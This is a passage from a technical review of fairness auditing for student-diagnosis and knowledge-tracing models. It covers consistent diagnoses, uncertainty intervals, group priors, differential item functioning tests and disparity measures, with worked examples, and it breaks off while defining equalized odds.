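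Identical records are rare in most data, so Li and colleagues copied every student's record to give each student a twin. They scored each pair as 1/(1 + d)², where d is the sum of the differences between the twins' proficiencies. A pair that differs by a total of 0.5 scores 0.44. They then averaged the scores, so an average of 1 means that all twins received identical diagnoses. None of the models that learn one free vector per student reached 1 on any of four datasets. Starting all students from the same constant raised NeuralCDM's score but did not bring it to 1, because training still processes the answers in random order.

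Even the item response model with a single ability scored below 1. Once the item parameters are fixed, that model has exactly one best ability for any record containing both right and wrong answers, so the differences between its twins must come from the training procedure, not the formula. This suggests that more careful training would also reduce the problem in the neural models, although it would not help with concepts a student has never practised.

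Two students with the same answers may get different advice by chance. Group averages are affected less, because random differences largely cancel over thousands of students. But an auditor who matches students one by one on their estimated proficiencies would match some of them wrongly.

Li and colleagues replace the free vector with an *encoder*, a two-layer network with positive weights that computes proficiencies directly from the answer record. The record has one entry per question: 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. A similar encoder computes each question's parameters from the answers it received. Students with identical answer records now always get the same diagnosis, and the score is 1 on all four datasets. Without the encoders, the same network scored between 0.38 and 0.61. The full network also predicted better than the competing models in most comparisons.

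The encoder is also *inductive*, meaning it can diagnose students who were not in the training data. *Beyond ID Embeddings* (2026) identifies new students and students with sparse records as the weak points of models with one vector per student, and those students are likely to matter in a fairness audit.

A perfect score is a weak guarantee, though, because a model that gave every student a proficiency of 0.5 would also score 1. Li and colleagues therefore also checked whether students with higher proficiencies did better on held-out questions, and their model did best on this test. The estimates still have three limits. Their unit is arbitrary, and a second training run could produce a different encoder that gives different proficiencies for the same record. Every answer feeds into every concept through a positive weight, so a right answer in geometry also raises the estimate for fractions,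 and the profile therefore partly reflects general ability. A skipped question counts as halfway between right and wrong, so a student who skips a hard question gets a higher proficiency than one who tries it and fails.

### How wide are the intervals, and for whom?

Item response theory gives a standard error with each ability estimate, but most neural diagnosis models give only the estimate. In *Unified Uncertainty Estimation for Cognitive Diagnosis Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) add intervals by replacing every parameter, including the network's weights, with a distribution and fitting its centre and spread during training. The spread of a student's proficiency distribution is the product of two factors, one that falls exponentially with the number of relevant answers and one that the model learns freely.

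To test the method, they took each student's 95 per cent interval for proficiency and ran its two ends through the network, which gives an interval for the chance of a right answer. They compared it with an ensemble, meaning several separately trained copies of the same model whose predictions supply the range. These are the results for NeuralCDM:

| Dataset | Coverage, new method | Average width | Coverage, ensemble | Average width |
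|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction subtraction (536 students) | 0.956 | 0.47 | 0.868 | 0.09 |
| High school mathematics (7,756 students) | 0.927 | 0.47 | 0.816 | 0.08 |
| Eedi mathematics platform (17,740 students) | 0.946 | 0.47 | 0.831 | 0.12 |

Coverage close to 0.95 doesn't show that the intervals contain students' true proficiency 95 per cent of the time. An answer is either right or wrong, so Wang and colleagues count a right answer as covered if any part of the interval lies above 0.5, and a wrong answer if any part lies below. An interval from 0.45 to 0.92 covers both outcomes. If we knew for certain that a student's chance of answering correctly was 0.7, the interval would shrink to that point and cover only 70 per cent of the answers. Coverage near 95 per cent therefore comes largely from the width of the intervals. Adding the intervals barely changed accuracy on the high school data,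 where NeuralCDM's AUC was 0.808 without them and 0.806 with them.

The method determines which students get the widest intervals, and this one gives them mainly to students with the fewest relevant answers. For NeuralCDM, the rank correlation between spread and number of answers ranged from −0.85 to −0.96, as expected, since the formula for spread includes a factor for the number of answers. If students from poorer families skip more homework, their diagnoses will be the least certain.

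In item response theory, precision also depends on how well the questions match the student's ability. The three-item test from the first section gives a standard error of 1.3 at ability 0.8, but 2.4 at ability 3 or −3. Bürkner and colleagues regard equal precision for all test takers as one part of fair measurement, but note that it is hard and sometimes impossible to achieve, because nearly all tests measure extreme abilities less precisely. If a test suits the average student, it will measure more students imprecisely in a group with many weak students.

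Zhang and colleagues define reliability differently. Their ReliCD also gives each student a mean and a variance for every concept, but training lowers the variance where the model has predicted the student's answers correctly more often. This made the predictions better calibrated, so that answers given a 70 per cent chance of being correct were correct closer to 70 per cent of the time. The average calibration error of NeuralCDM fell from 4.5 to 1.2 percentage points on e-Math, a set of school mathematics exercises, and from 1.6 to 0.8 on a Brazilian college entrance examination.

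In item response theory, answers that are easier to predict give a less precise estimate of ability. For a given number of questions, ability is estimated most precisely when the student has an even chance of answering each question correctly, which is also when the answers are hardest to predict. A student who gets everything wrong is easy to predict, but the answers show only that the student's ability is low, not how low.

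In *Knowing When to Defer*, Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) measured the uncertainty of knowledge-tracing predictions with Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats each prediction many times with random parts of the trained network switched off and records how much the results vary. They proposed handing the most uncertain fifth of predictions to a teacher. Setting these aside raised accuracy on the rest by 2.3 to 3.0 percentage points across three networks, including AKT.

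Mitton and colleagues also checked which students' predictions would be deferred to a teacher. The system deferred 16 to 23 per cent of predictions in each ability quartile, with the lowest rate, 16 to 17 per cent, in the weakest. They call this fair because the system does not hand weak students to teachers by default. One could object that these students would get slightly less of the teacher's attention. The check did not cover gender, income or ethnicity.

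Mitton and colleagues found that dropout variance raised AUC about five times as much as a signal from the two-parameter model. That signal was how close the model's predicted chance of a correct answer came to 0.5, which measures uncertainty about the next answer and doesn't use the standard error of the ability estimate. They therefore haven't shown that dropout beats item response theory's own measure of uncertainty about a student.

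Other methods leave out part of the uncertainty. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Knowledge Tracing*, represent a student's state as a distribution and train the network to be less affected by lucky guesses and careless slips. But the distribution is over a hidden vector, so it does not give an interval around an ability estimate. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) adds intervals to a neural item response model of how AI systems perform on benchmarks. It includes uncertainty only for ability and difficulty and keeps discrimination and guessing fixed, because including their uncertainty harmed calibration.

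### What a prior does to a student's score

A prior enters an ability estimate through a weighted average. The weight of the student's own estimate is its information, which is one over the squared standard error, and the weight of the prior mean is one over the prior variance:

combined estimate = (information × own estimate + prior mean / prior variance) / (information + 1 / prior variance)

A student's estimate can be combined with a prior approximately by treating the uncertainty as a normal distribution. The student from the first section has an estimate of 0.80 with information of 0.58. With a prior of mean 0 and variance 1, the combined estimate is (0.58 × 0.80 + 0) / 1.58 = 0.29. If the student belongs to a group with an average ability of −0.5 and the model uses that as the prior mean, the combined estimate is (0.464 − 0.5) / 1.58 = −0.02. The predicted chance of a correct answer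 on an item of difficulty 0 falls from 57 to 49 per cent, although the student's answers are the same. To get back to 0.29, the student would need an estimate of 1.66 from the answers alone.

More evidence weakens the prior. The table keeps the student's own estimate at 0.80 and changes only the information:

| Information | Standard error | Result with prior mean 0 | Result with prior mean −0.5 |
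|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 1.31 | 0.29 | −0.02 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| 11 | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

Using one prior for everybody also distorts comparisons between groups. If two groups have true averages of 0.5 and −0.5 and each student has information of 0.58, a common prior with mean 0 shrinks the averages to about 0.18 and −0.18, so a real gap of 1 looks like a gap of 0.37. A common prior can also create a gap where none exists. If two groups both average 1, but one has answered many questions (information 8) and the other only three (information 0.58), their shrunken averages are 0.89 and 0.37.

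Able students in the less precisely measured group lose the most. *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access* (2020) gives a formula for the chance of admission when a college shrinks its estimates in this way. For example, with a cutoff of 1 and a prior with mean 0 and variance 1, a student whose true ability is 1.5 has a 75 per cent chance of admission if the information is 5, but only 50 per cent if it is 2. The prior is the same in both cases, so the gap doesn't come from a difference in the groups' average ability.

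### Should the prior depend on the group?

An analyst can compare group averages without scoring individuals. Jewsbury (2026), in *Group-Level Inference with Micro-Assessments*, estimates a group's average directly by finding the value that makes the group's answers most likely, allowing for every ability its members might have. The standard error is roughly the square root of (ability variance + 1/information) / number of students. With 400 students, information of 0.58 each and a variance of 1, that is about 0.08, although each student's own standard error is 1.3. When Jewsbury resampled data from NAEP, the American national assessment, the averages stayed nearly unbiased even with one question per student. The method assumes that the item parameters are known and that ability is normally distributed, and with one question per student the estimates depend mostly on the second assumption.

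This approach gives each group its own mean, in effect a group-specific prior. Few people would object to using such a prior to report on groups, but using it to score individuals is disputed.

The argument for group-specific priors is statistical. If the groups really differ by the assumed amount, then among students with identical answers, those from the group with the lower average have lower ability on average, and the group-specific estimate has the smaller average error. There is also evidence for shrinkage in general. In *Regularized Bayesian calibration and scoring of the WD-FAB IRT model* (2020), a study of a work-disability questionnaire, shrunken scores generally predicted held-out answers better than less shrunken ones and better preserved people's relative order. That study did not test group-specific priors, which change the order of people from different groups.

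Background information about students also helps estimate the item parameters. *The role of collateral information about examinees in item parameter estimation* distinguishes cases where such information only makes the estimates more precise from cases where correct results require it. For example, if a school gives an easier test to its weaker classes, a model that assumes the same average ability in all classes will underestimate the difficulty gap between the two tests.

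A group-specific prior, however, lowers a student's score because of how other people performed. It most harms able students in the group with the lower mean. In the admissions model of *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access*, imprecise tests already put these students at a disadvantage, and a lower prior mean would reduce their chances further. *On the choice of using raw or demographically-corrected scores* (2026) raises a related objection to adjusting screening-test scores for age and education: people with the same age and years of schooling get the same adjustment, although their relevant background knowledge can differ. Such corrections typically raise the scores of people with less schooling, whereas a group prior would lower them, but both treat a group's members as more alike than they are.

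The group average may be wrong, for instance because some questions are biased against the group, and the prior then passes that error on to every member. Even an accurate average may reflect years of worse teaching. *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?* (2021) describes both the worry that group indicators reproduce existing inequalities and recent work that argues for including them. *A Human-Centered Review of Algorithms in Decision-Making in Higher Education* (2023) found that 27 of 62 papers included protected attributes such as race, sex or age, and cites one study in which they did not improve dropout prediction.

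Neural diagnosis models rarely state whether they pull a student's ability estimate toward the average of all students or the average of the student's own group. ReliCD centres its prior on the average of all students, so it pulls a student with few answers toward whichever group dominates the data. The extensions of NeuralCDM that use parents' occupation or region instead pull the estimate toward students with similar backgrounds, using weights learned from the data rather than set explicitly.

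It is reasonable to use group-specific means when reporting on groups but not when making decisions about individuals. Leaving them out of individual decisions loses little accuracy when students have answered enough well-matched questions. With 45 such questions, the two priors in the example give estimates that differ by only 0.04. For a student with three answers, the estimates differ by 0.3, and asking more questions would improve the estimate more than either prior would.

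## Do two groups differ in ability, or do the questions favour one of them?

Asking more questions weakens the influence of a prior but doesn't correct for questions that favour one group. In a mathematics test with 31 items, 28 per cent of boys and 16 per cent of girls answered item 20 correctly. The boys may have been better at the mathematics the test measures, or the item may have been harder for girls than for boys of the same ability. The example comes from *Differential Item Functioning*, a course text that Derek Briggs wrote with the AI tool Claude Code.

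Psychometricians call a difference in ability between groups *impact*. An item shows *differential item functioning* (DIF) when students of equal ability but from different groups have unequal chances of answering it correctly. A test has *measurement invariance* if students of equal ability always have equal chances, whatever their group. Analysts compare the *focal group*, which may be at a disadvantage (here the girls), with a *reference group*.

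An item with DIF may still be fair, for instance if it measures a relevant skill in which the groups really differ. A test can also be unfair without any DIF. Briggs gives the example of groups whose abilities really differ because they had unequal opportunities to learn.

DIF is easiest to describe in terms of log odds, the number that goes into the S-shaped function σ. Log odds of 0 mean a chance of 0.5. In the two-parameter model, written with an intercept d instead of a difficulty, the log odds of a correct answer are

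reference group: aθ + d

focal group: (a + γ)θ + d + δ

At ability θ, the two groups' log odds of a correct answer differ by δ + γθ. If γ is 0 and δ is not, the difference is the same at every ability and the DIF is *uniform*. If γ is not 0, the difference changes with ability and the DIF is *non-uniform*. The table shows an item with uniform DIF (a = 1, d = 0, δ = −0.6) and one with non-uniform DIF, whose discrimination is 1.5 in the reference group and 0.6 in the focal group.

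| Ability | Uniform, reference | Uniform, focal | Non-uniform, reference | Non-uniform, focal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.77 |

The uniform penalty of 0.6 lowers focal students' probability of a correct answer by 15 percentage points at ability 0, but by only 5 at ability −2 and 8 at ability 2. The non-uniform item favours weak students in the focal group and strong students in the reference group, so the two effects could cancel out completely in an average over all students.

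### Two explanations for the same answers

A review from November 2026, also called *Differential Item Functioning*, shows why answers alone cannot separate DIF from impact. Its authors, Gabriel Wallin and Qi Huang, start with uniform DIF, where a focal student's log odds are aθ + d + δ. Now add a constant c to the ability of every focal student and subtract a × c from the δ of every item. The log odds become

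a(θ + c) + d + (δ − ac) = aθ + d + δ

The terms in c cancel, so every focal student keeps exactly the same chance on every item, and nothing changes for the reference group. The data can't rule out the shifted version, and testing more students doesn't help because both versions give the same probabilities for every answer. The free choice of zero in item response theory moves everyone by the same amount, but this shift moves one group relative to the other and so changes the gap between them.

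Wallin and Huang illustrate the consequences with five Rasch items. Items 1 to 3 work alike for both groups, and items 4 and 5 favour the focal group by 0.6 and 0.8 in log odds. If an analyst wrongly assumes that item 5 also works alike and uses it as the anchor, setting its difference to 0 forces c to be 0.8. The last column gives the chance of a correct answer for a focal student whose true ability is 0, if every item has difficulty 0 in the reference group.

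| Item | True difference | Difference with item 5 as anchor | Chance under both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.69 |

The three fair items now look biased against the focal group, and the most biased item looks fair. The focal group's estimated average ability rises by 0.8, so if the group is really 0.5 behind the reference group, the analyst will report that it is 0.3 ahead.

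The shift leaves some comparisons unchanged. In both versions, item 5 favours the focal group by 0.8 more than item 1 does. The analyst can therefore tell that the two items do not work alike relative to each other, but not which item causes the difference. If every item is equally biased, the analyst lacks even this evidence, because a Rasch test on which every item is 0.5 harder for the focal group produces the same answers as a fair test taken by a focal group that is 0.5 less able.

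Estimating a separate model for each group doesn't distinguish a difference in ability from questions that favour one group. Briggs considers two groups with average abilities of 0 and 0.5. Software that sets each group's mean to 0 will make every item look 0.5 harder for the weaker group, although no item favours either group. Separate neural networks for boys and girls would be no easier to compare.

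### What an auditor has to assume

The auditor cannot choose between the versions from the answers alone and needs a further assumption. The most direct one is an anchor, an item assumed to work alike in both groups. If item 1 is such an item, setting its δ to 0 leaves only c = 0 (if discriminations can also differ between groups, the anchor must have the same discrimination in both). The auditor has to trust whoever chose the anchor, because a single wrong anchor shifts the scale without worsening the fit. If one of several anchors is wrong, a single shift usually cannot compensate for it, so the error may show up as poor fit. More anchors link the groups more precisely, but each one added could be biased.

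*Purification* uses the data to choose the anchors. The analyst starts with a provisional set, often all the items, removes those that show DIF, and repeats the analysis until the set stops changing. A simplified version treats the average difference over the current set as zero and drops every item more than 0.43 from it. In the five-item example the average is 0.28, so only item 5 drops out. The average of the other four is 0.15, so item 4 drops out too. The three fair items remain, and the scale is correct.

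Suppose instead that the true differences are 0, 0, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8. The average is 0.44, and the two fair items drop out because they are 0.44 below it. The remaining three items average 0.73 and all lie close to that value, so the procedure stops with three biased items as its anchors. Purification therefore relies on the starting set being mostly fair. Zwick, Ye and Isham (2013) ran simulations in *An Investigation of the Efficacy of Criterion Refinement Procedures* to test the common belief that purification always makes DIF results more accurate, and found that it does not always do so.

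The *sparsity* assumption is that only a few items have DIF. Among the equivalent versions, the analyst chooses the one with the smallest sum of absolute differences, which in the Rasch model means placing zero at the median difference. In the original example, the median is 0 and the sum is 1.4, compared with 2.6 when item 5 is the anchor. In the example with three biased items, the median is 0.6, and the fair items again look biased. Another rule sets the average difference to zero, which is right only if the biases in the two directions cancel. The table gives the error in the focal group's average ability under each rule.

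| Rule | Two biased items (0, 0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) | Three biased items (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Item 1 as anchor | 0 | 0 |
| Item 5 as anchor | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Purification, as above | 0 | 0.73 |
| Sparsity | 0 | 0.6 |
| Differences average zero | 0.28 | 0.44 |

Analysts often impose sparsity with a penalty that shrinks small DIF effects to exactly zero during model fitting. Wallin and Huang's earlier paper, *A Regularised Latent-Class Item Response Model for Detecting Measurement Non-Invariance* (2026), shows that without known anchors, the penalty also determines the common scale, and that DIF becomes hard to distinguish from ability if it is pervasive.

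Mild violations may do little harm. *Accounting for Measurement Bias* (2025), a study of country rankings in international assessments, simulated tests in which some items had large DIF, between 1 and 3, and all the others had small random amounts. When the small amounts were at most 0.1 or 0.2 in either direction, the study's sparsity method beat all its competitors. At 0.3 it did about as well as most of them and sometimes slightly worse. But the small biases were as likely to help a group as to hurt it, so the simulations do not represent a test in which most items are slightly biased against the same group. Wallin and Huang list that situation as an unsolved problem. They advise analysts to report how much the results change under different plausible assumptions, instead of simply choosing the version that fits best. They also warn that ordinary confidence intervals are too narrow when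 the same answers were used to choose the anchors.

The choice of anchors can matter a great deal with a short questionnaire, because each anchor has a large influence on the result. Zheng (2026), in *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales*, studied four survey questions about child-rearing that political scientists use to measure authoritarianism. Black Americans score higher than White Americans on them, but a preference for children who respect their elders may express a family norm rather than a liking for hierarchy. Using the questions that seemed to work alike for both groups as anchors made the gap smaller but did not remove it.

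### How to test an item

The usual tests compare students from both groups who have similar scores. The total score, or the ability estimate, serves as the anchor here, so the tests are only as good as the items behind it. In *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure* (1986), Holland and Thayer described how to use an existing method for tables of counts:

1. Sort the students into levels by total score, for example into ten groups of similar size.
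2. At each level, count the right and wrong answers to the item in each group.
3. At each level, multiply the reference group's right answers by the focal group's wrong answers and divide by the number of students at that level. Add up the results.
4. Do the same with the focal group's right answers and the reference group's wrong answers.
5. Divide the sum from step 3 by the sum from step 4.

The result is an odds ratio. A value of 1 means no DIF, and a value above 1 means that the item favours the reference group. Here is an invented example with two levels and 100 students from each group at each level:

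| Level | Reference right | Reference wrong | Focal right | Focal wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 | 60 | 27 | 73 |
| High | 80 | 20 | 69 | 31 |

Step 3 gives 40 × 73 / 200 + 80 × 31 / 200 = 27. Step 4 gives 27 × 60 / 200 + 69 × 20 / 200 = 15. The odds ratio is 27 / 15 = 1.8, and its natural logarithm is 0.59, so focal students face a penalty of about 0.6 in log-odds compared with reference students at the same level.

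The American testing organisation ETS multiplies the logarithm by −2.35 to get delta, which is −1.38 here. A negative delta means the item favours the reference group. An item is in category A (negligible) if the size of delta is below 1 or delta is not significantly different from 0. It is in category C (large) if the size of delta is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1. All other items are in category B. A penalty of 0.6 therefore puts an item only in category B, even though it lowers the chance that a student of average ability answers correctly by 15 percentage points.

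Briggs applies the procedure to the mathematics test, which 755 girls and 745 boys took. Item 20 has an odds ratio of 1.86 and a delta of −1.45, so boys found it easier than girls with similar scores. Two more items are in category B, one favouring boys and one favouring girls, and the other 28 are in category A. On item 8, 55 per cent of boys and 47 per cent of girls answered correctly, but the difference was no longer significant after matching. Of the eight items with significant differences, four favour boys and four favour girls, so much of the DIF should cancel in the total score. Even small biases would add up if they all favoured the same group.

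The Mantel-Haenszel procedure has a firm basis in the Rasch model, where the total score contains all the information about ability. Zwick (1989) explains in *When Do Item Response Function and Mantel-Haenszel Definitions of Differential Item Functioning Coincide?* that Holland and Thayer had shown that items with the same response curve in both groups should pass under this model. If items differ in discrimination, students with the same total can differ in ability, and this guarantee no longer holds.

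Mantel-Haenszel is also poor at finding non-uniform DIF. Logistic regression handles both kinds by predicting the answer from

log odds = β₀ + β₁ × score + β₂ × group + β₃ × score × group

The analyst fits the equation with the score only, then adds the group term, then the product. Each fit has a deviance, which is twice the total cross-entropy loss. If adding the group term lowers the deviance by more than 3.84, this indicates uniform DIF at the 5 per cent significance level. If adding the product lowers it by more than 3.84, this indicates non-uniform DIF. For item 20, the group term lowers the deviance by 18.5 and the product by only 0.002, so the DIF is uniform. For item 1, the group term lowers the deviance by 1.95, which is not significant.

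Using an ability estimate instead of the total score allows for differences in discrimination between items. The software package lordif estimates everyone's ability, tests every item for DIF by logistic regression, and gives each item with DIF separate parameters for each group. It then re-estimates ability, using the remaining items as anchors, and repeats the process until the same items show DIF twice in a row.

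Residual tests avoid estimating separate parameters for each group. The analyst fits one item response model to all the students and subtracts the predicted chance of a correct answer from each student's score of 1 or 0. If the model predicts 0.43 for a question that 50 per cent of the reference group and 35 per cent of the focal group answer correctly, the groups' average residuals are 0.07 and −0.08. A significant gap between these averages indicates uniform DIF, and a gap between the average squared residuals indicates non-uniform DIF. An auditor can calculate residuals for any model that outputs probabilities, including a neural one, but the test depends on the model using the same item parameters for both groups.

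All these tests require at least hundreds of students per group, which limits the groups an auditor can study. An item might be fair to girls and to multilingual students in general but still disadvantage multilingual girls. Wallin and Huang describe a multilevel model that estimates the extra effect for each combination of characteristics and shrinks it towards zero if the combination has few students. Other methods search for hidden groups, such as students who interpret questions differently. These methods can wrongly identify two kinds of students when ability is unusually distributed, because the results of a fair test taken by a mixture of strong and weak students also look as if they come from two groups.

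### Can a language model spot a biased question?

Analysts can only run these tests after students have answered the question. In *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, Maeda and Lu (2025) tried to predict DIF from the wording. They had DIF results for eight pairs of groups on 42,180 English and mathematics items from American state tests for grades 3 to 11. They trained DeBERTa, a language model built to analyse text rather than generate it, on about 80 per cent of the items and tested it on a tenth. The table shows the share of the variation in DIF that the model explained in that tenth.

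| Focal and reference group | Items | Average number of focal students per item | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female and male | 42,176 | 1,323 | 0.32 |
| Asian and White | 34,515 | 253 | 0.20 |
| Hispanic and White | 41,695 | 1,014 | 0.16 |
| Lower and higher income | 42,175 | 1,404 | 0.12 |
| Black and White | 32,617 | 244 | 0.11 |
| Students with and without disabilities | 35,049 | 324 | 0.11 |
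| English learners and others | 27,089 | 438 | 0.08 |
| Native American and White | 4,682 | 166 | 0.04 |

The predictions are worst for Native American students, the group for which ordinary DIF tests also have the least data. More data might not be enough, since the model did much better on gender than on income with similar numbers of students. The model's input also left out the reading passages that came with 37 per cent of the items.

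Maeda and Lu then calculated how much each word contributed to the predictions. Some effects looked like noise, such as those of "a" and "is". Items with names such as John, Karen and Aaron tended to favour White students. In an item that favoured students without disabilities, the phrase "dog walks" stood out, possibly because some students with disabilities can't walk a dog. But many of the influential words were part of the subject being tested, such as "equation" and "summarize". Words that predicted an advantage for girls tended to appear in writing tasks. Girls may write better than boys with the same overall score, in which case the DIF reflects a skill that the test is supposed to measure. Deleting "summarize" would not change that, because the word is only correlated with the DIF and may just mark the type of task.

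Maeda and Lu also calculated the DIF training labels by comparing students with equal ability estimates from the same tests, so a bias that runs through a whole test would not appear in the labels, and the model could not learn it. The method could still help pick out questions for a human reviewer to look at first.

Simulated test takers are a less promising shortcut so far. In *Auditing Item Fairness With AI-Simulated Personas*, a conference paper from April 2026, four language models answered a depression questionnaire in the role of people from different backgrounds. Their answers showed DIF by gender, but in a different pattern from real people's answers.

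### What a network learns from a biased item

Suppose nobody has noticed the penalty of 0.6, and answers to the item go into the training data. Among students of ability 0, 50 per cent of the reference group and 35 per cent of the focal group answer correctly. A Rasch model without group information must give them all the same prediction. If the groups are equally large and the ability estimates come from fair items, the best prediction is about 0.43, which is 0.07 too low for the reference group and 0.07 too high for the focal group. If the focal group makes up only a fifth of the students, the best prediction is 0.47, which is 0.03 too low for the reference group and 0.12 too high for the focal group.

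A flexible network can do better if other answers give away the student's group. Say that a student is known to have ability 0 from many fair items and has also answered 40 items with the same penalty of 0.6, getting 26 of them wrong. This record is about six times as likely for a focal student as for a reference student. With equally large groups, the student has an 86 per cent chance of being in the focal group, and the best prediction for the next biased item is 0.86 × 0.35 + 0.14 × 0.50 = 0.37. No one has told the network about groups, and it needn't represent them as such. It only has to learn that students who do unexpectedly badly on certain items also do badly on others like them. If the answers reveal the group completely, the predictions are correct for both groups:

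| At ability 0 | Reference group | Focal group |
|---|---|---|
| Students who answer correctly | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Prediction without group information | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Prediction if answers reveal the group | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Prediction if the item were fair | 0.50 | 0.50 |

An auditor who compares predictions with recorded answers will find an error in the Rasch model and none in the network. But the item is still biased, and the network is accurate because it has learned to predict a lower chance of success for focal students than for equally able reference students.

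There is some evidence that answers can reveal a student's group. *Using Interpretable Machine Learning for Differential Item Functioning Detection in Psychometric Tests* reverses the DIF question by testing whether an answer helps to predict a student's group once ability is known. Its random forests, which combine many decision trees, predicted primary school pupils' migration background from their ability scores and single answers on a reading test. One item appeared unfair on every criterion. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes a method that removes sensitive information from the student vectors in diagnosis models. This method is useful only if the vectors contain such information.

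Biased items also distort the ability estimates. Take a student of ability 0 in the focal group and a test of 40 items, all of difficulty 0 for the reference group. If ten of the items carry the penalty, the student's expected score is 18.5 instead of 20, and the ability estimate drops to about −0.15. If all 40 carry it, the estimate drops to −0.6. Then even a plain Rasch model gives the student a 0.35 probability of answering each item correctly, and its predictions will pass every check against recorded answers. The same problem arises in NeuralCDM when all the items on a single concept are biased. If every exercise on percentages is a long word problem, students who are still learning the language will get a low proficiency estimate for percentages, and the predictions will fit their answers. Each concept therefore needs its own anchor items.

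Whether the network's prediction is a mistake depends on its use. A tutoring program should use 0.35 if it is only predicting whether a student will get this exercise right. If it treats the same number as evidence that the student hasn't understood the concept, it may send the student back to material they already know.

It follows that auditors should test the answers for DIF before training, and not rely on the model's errors to reveal it. A DIF test on the predictions would also find the gap between 0.50 and 0.35, as long as the auditor matches students on an ability estimate from fair items. Once an item turns out to have DIF, there are several ways to handle it:

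- Removing the item gets rid of the suspected bias, but the test may then cover less of the subject.
- Giving the item separate parameters for each group keeps its information about students within a group, but it no longer helps to compare the groups.
- Adjusting the scoring with other data keeps the item in the test. *Reducing Differential Item Functioning via Process Data* (2025) attributes DIF to a second, irrelevant trait that is more common in one group, and uses records of what students did on screen to correct for it. In its case study, the first ability estimates still treated every item as free of DIF.

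### Fair predictions of the wrong outcome

Biased items are one case of a wider problem in machine learning. A model is trained to predict something recorded in the data, such as a right answer, but its users care about something else, such as understanding, which the data don't include. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, call a systematic difference between the two *target variable bias*, and criticise the practice of judging predictions against recorded labels as if the labels were the truth. They identify five sources of this bias, including measurement error and the effect of decisions on outcomes, as when a student gets extra help because a model predicted a poor result, and then passes.

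*Achieving Fair Inference Using Error-Prone Outcomes* (Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues, 2021) uses an example from health care to show what a measurement model can do about this. American insurers used an algorithm that chose patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, so Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same risk score. The algorithm still looked fair when judged by costs, because patients with the same risk score had similar costs regardless of race.

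Boeschoten and colleagues compared three ways of calculating a risk score from the previous year's records:

1. The first score predicts costs and closely imitates the commercial algorithm, with a rank correlation of 0.82.
2. The parity-corrected score also predicts costs. It includes race when estimating the effects of the other variables, then treats every patient as Black when making predictions, so that patients who differ only in race get the same score.
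3. The latent score makes the same correction but replaces costs with "true health", an unobserved variable that the model infers from eight indicators. They include costs, the number of chronic conditions, blood pressure and the severity of diabetes.

The researchers fitted the models on half of the data and made predictions for the other half. To compare the scores, they calculated how many fewer chronic conditions White patients had than Black patients with the same risk score.

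| Risk score | Difference in chronic conditions | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted costs | −0.963 | −1.063 to −0.864 |
| Predicted costs, parity-corrected | −0.577 | −0.677 to −0.478 |
| Latent health | −0.051 | −0.113 to 0.012 |

Correcting the cost predictions for race removed less than half of the difference, while predicting latent health removed almost all of it. Boeschoten and colleagues also tested the indicators for DIF, treating each one like an item on a test. At the same level of latent health, White patients' costs were 21.9 per cent higher (interval 18.7 to 25.2 per cent). The caption of their DIF table gives the opposite direction, but their text and their plot of costs against chronic conditions both show higher costs for White patients. The risk scores could be made fairer without allowing for such differences.

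The number of chronic conditions is a convenient benchmark, but it is also one of the eight indicators the model uses to infer health, so a score built partly to predict it will naturally do better on it than a score built to predict costs. It also has the largest DIF estimate of the eight, 0.453. The intervals for all eight exclude zero, although two of the effects are small. A DIF estimate for one indicator makes sense only if other indicators, the anchors, work the same way in both groups. The results depend on that assumption, just as they do for a test.

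A school that wants to predict attainment could use the same design, with course grades, standardised tests and teachers' ratings as indicators. That would help if, say, only the ratings favoured one group. If all the indicators favoured that group to the same degree, the advantage would appear in the model as higher attainment.

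## How is a group disparity in predictions measured?

An auditor who trusts every recorded answer must still choose what to compare between groups, and the usual measures can give conflicting results for the same model. In the invented example below, a model predicts whether 40 students will answer their next item correctly. Half are in the reference group and half in the focal group, and the model gives only three different predictions.

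| Predicted chance | Reference right | Reference wrong | Focal right | Focal wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 8 |

A tutoring program lets a student move on if the predicted chance of a right answer is at least 0.5, and otherwise assigns more practice. In the formulas, R is the predicted chance, D is 1 if the student moves on, Y is 1 if the answer turns out right, and G is the group.

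### Five measures of one model

*Statistical parity* requires the same share of favourable decisions in both groups:

P(D = 1 | G = reference) = P(D = 1 | G = focal)

Here 15 of 20 reference students move on and 10 of 20 focal students do, a difference of 0.25. Any such gap violates statistical parity, even if the groups really differ in how often they succeed, as they do in this example, where reference students get 60 per cent of answers right and focal students 45 per cent. A cutoff can also enlarge the difference. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared students eligible for free school meals with other students on the Eedi mathematics platform. The groups' shares of right answers differed by 0.07, but their shares of predictions above 0.5 differed by about 0.11 in all four models tested.

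*Equalized odds* compares students whose answers turn out the same:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = reference) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = focal), for y = 1 and y = 0

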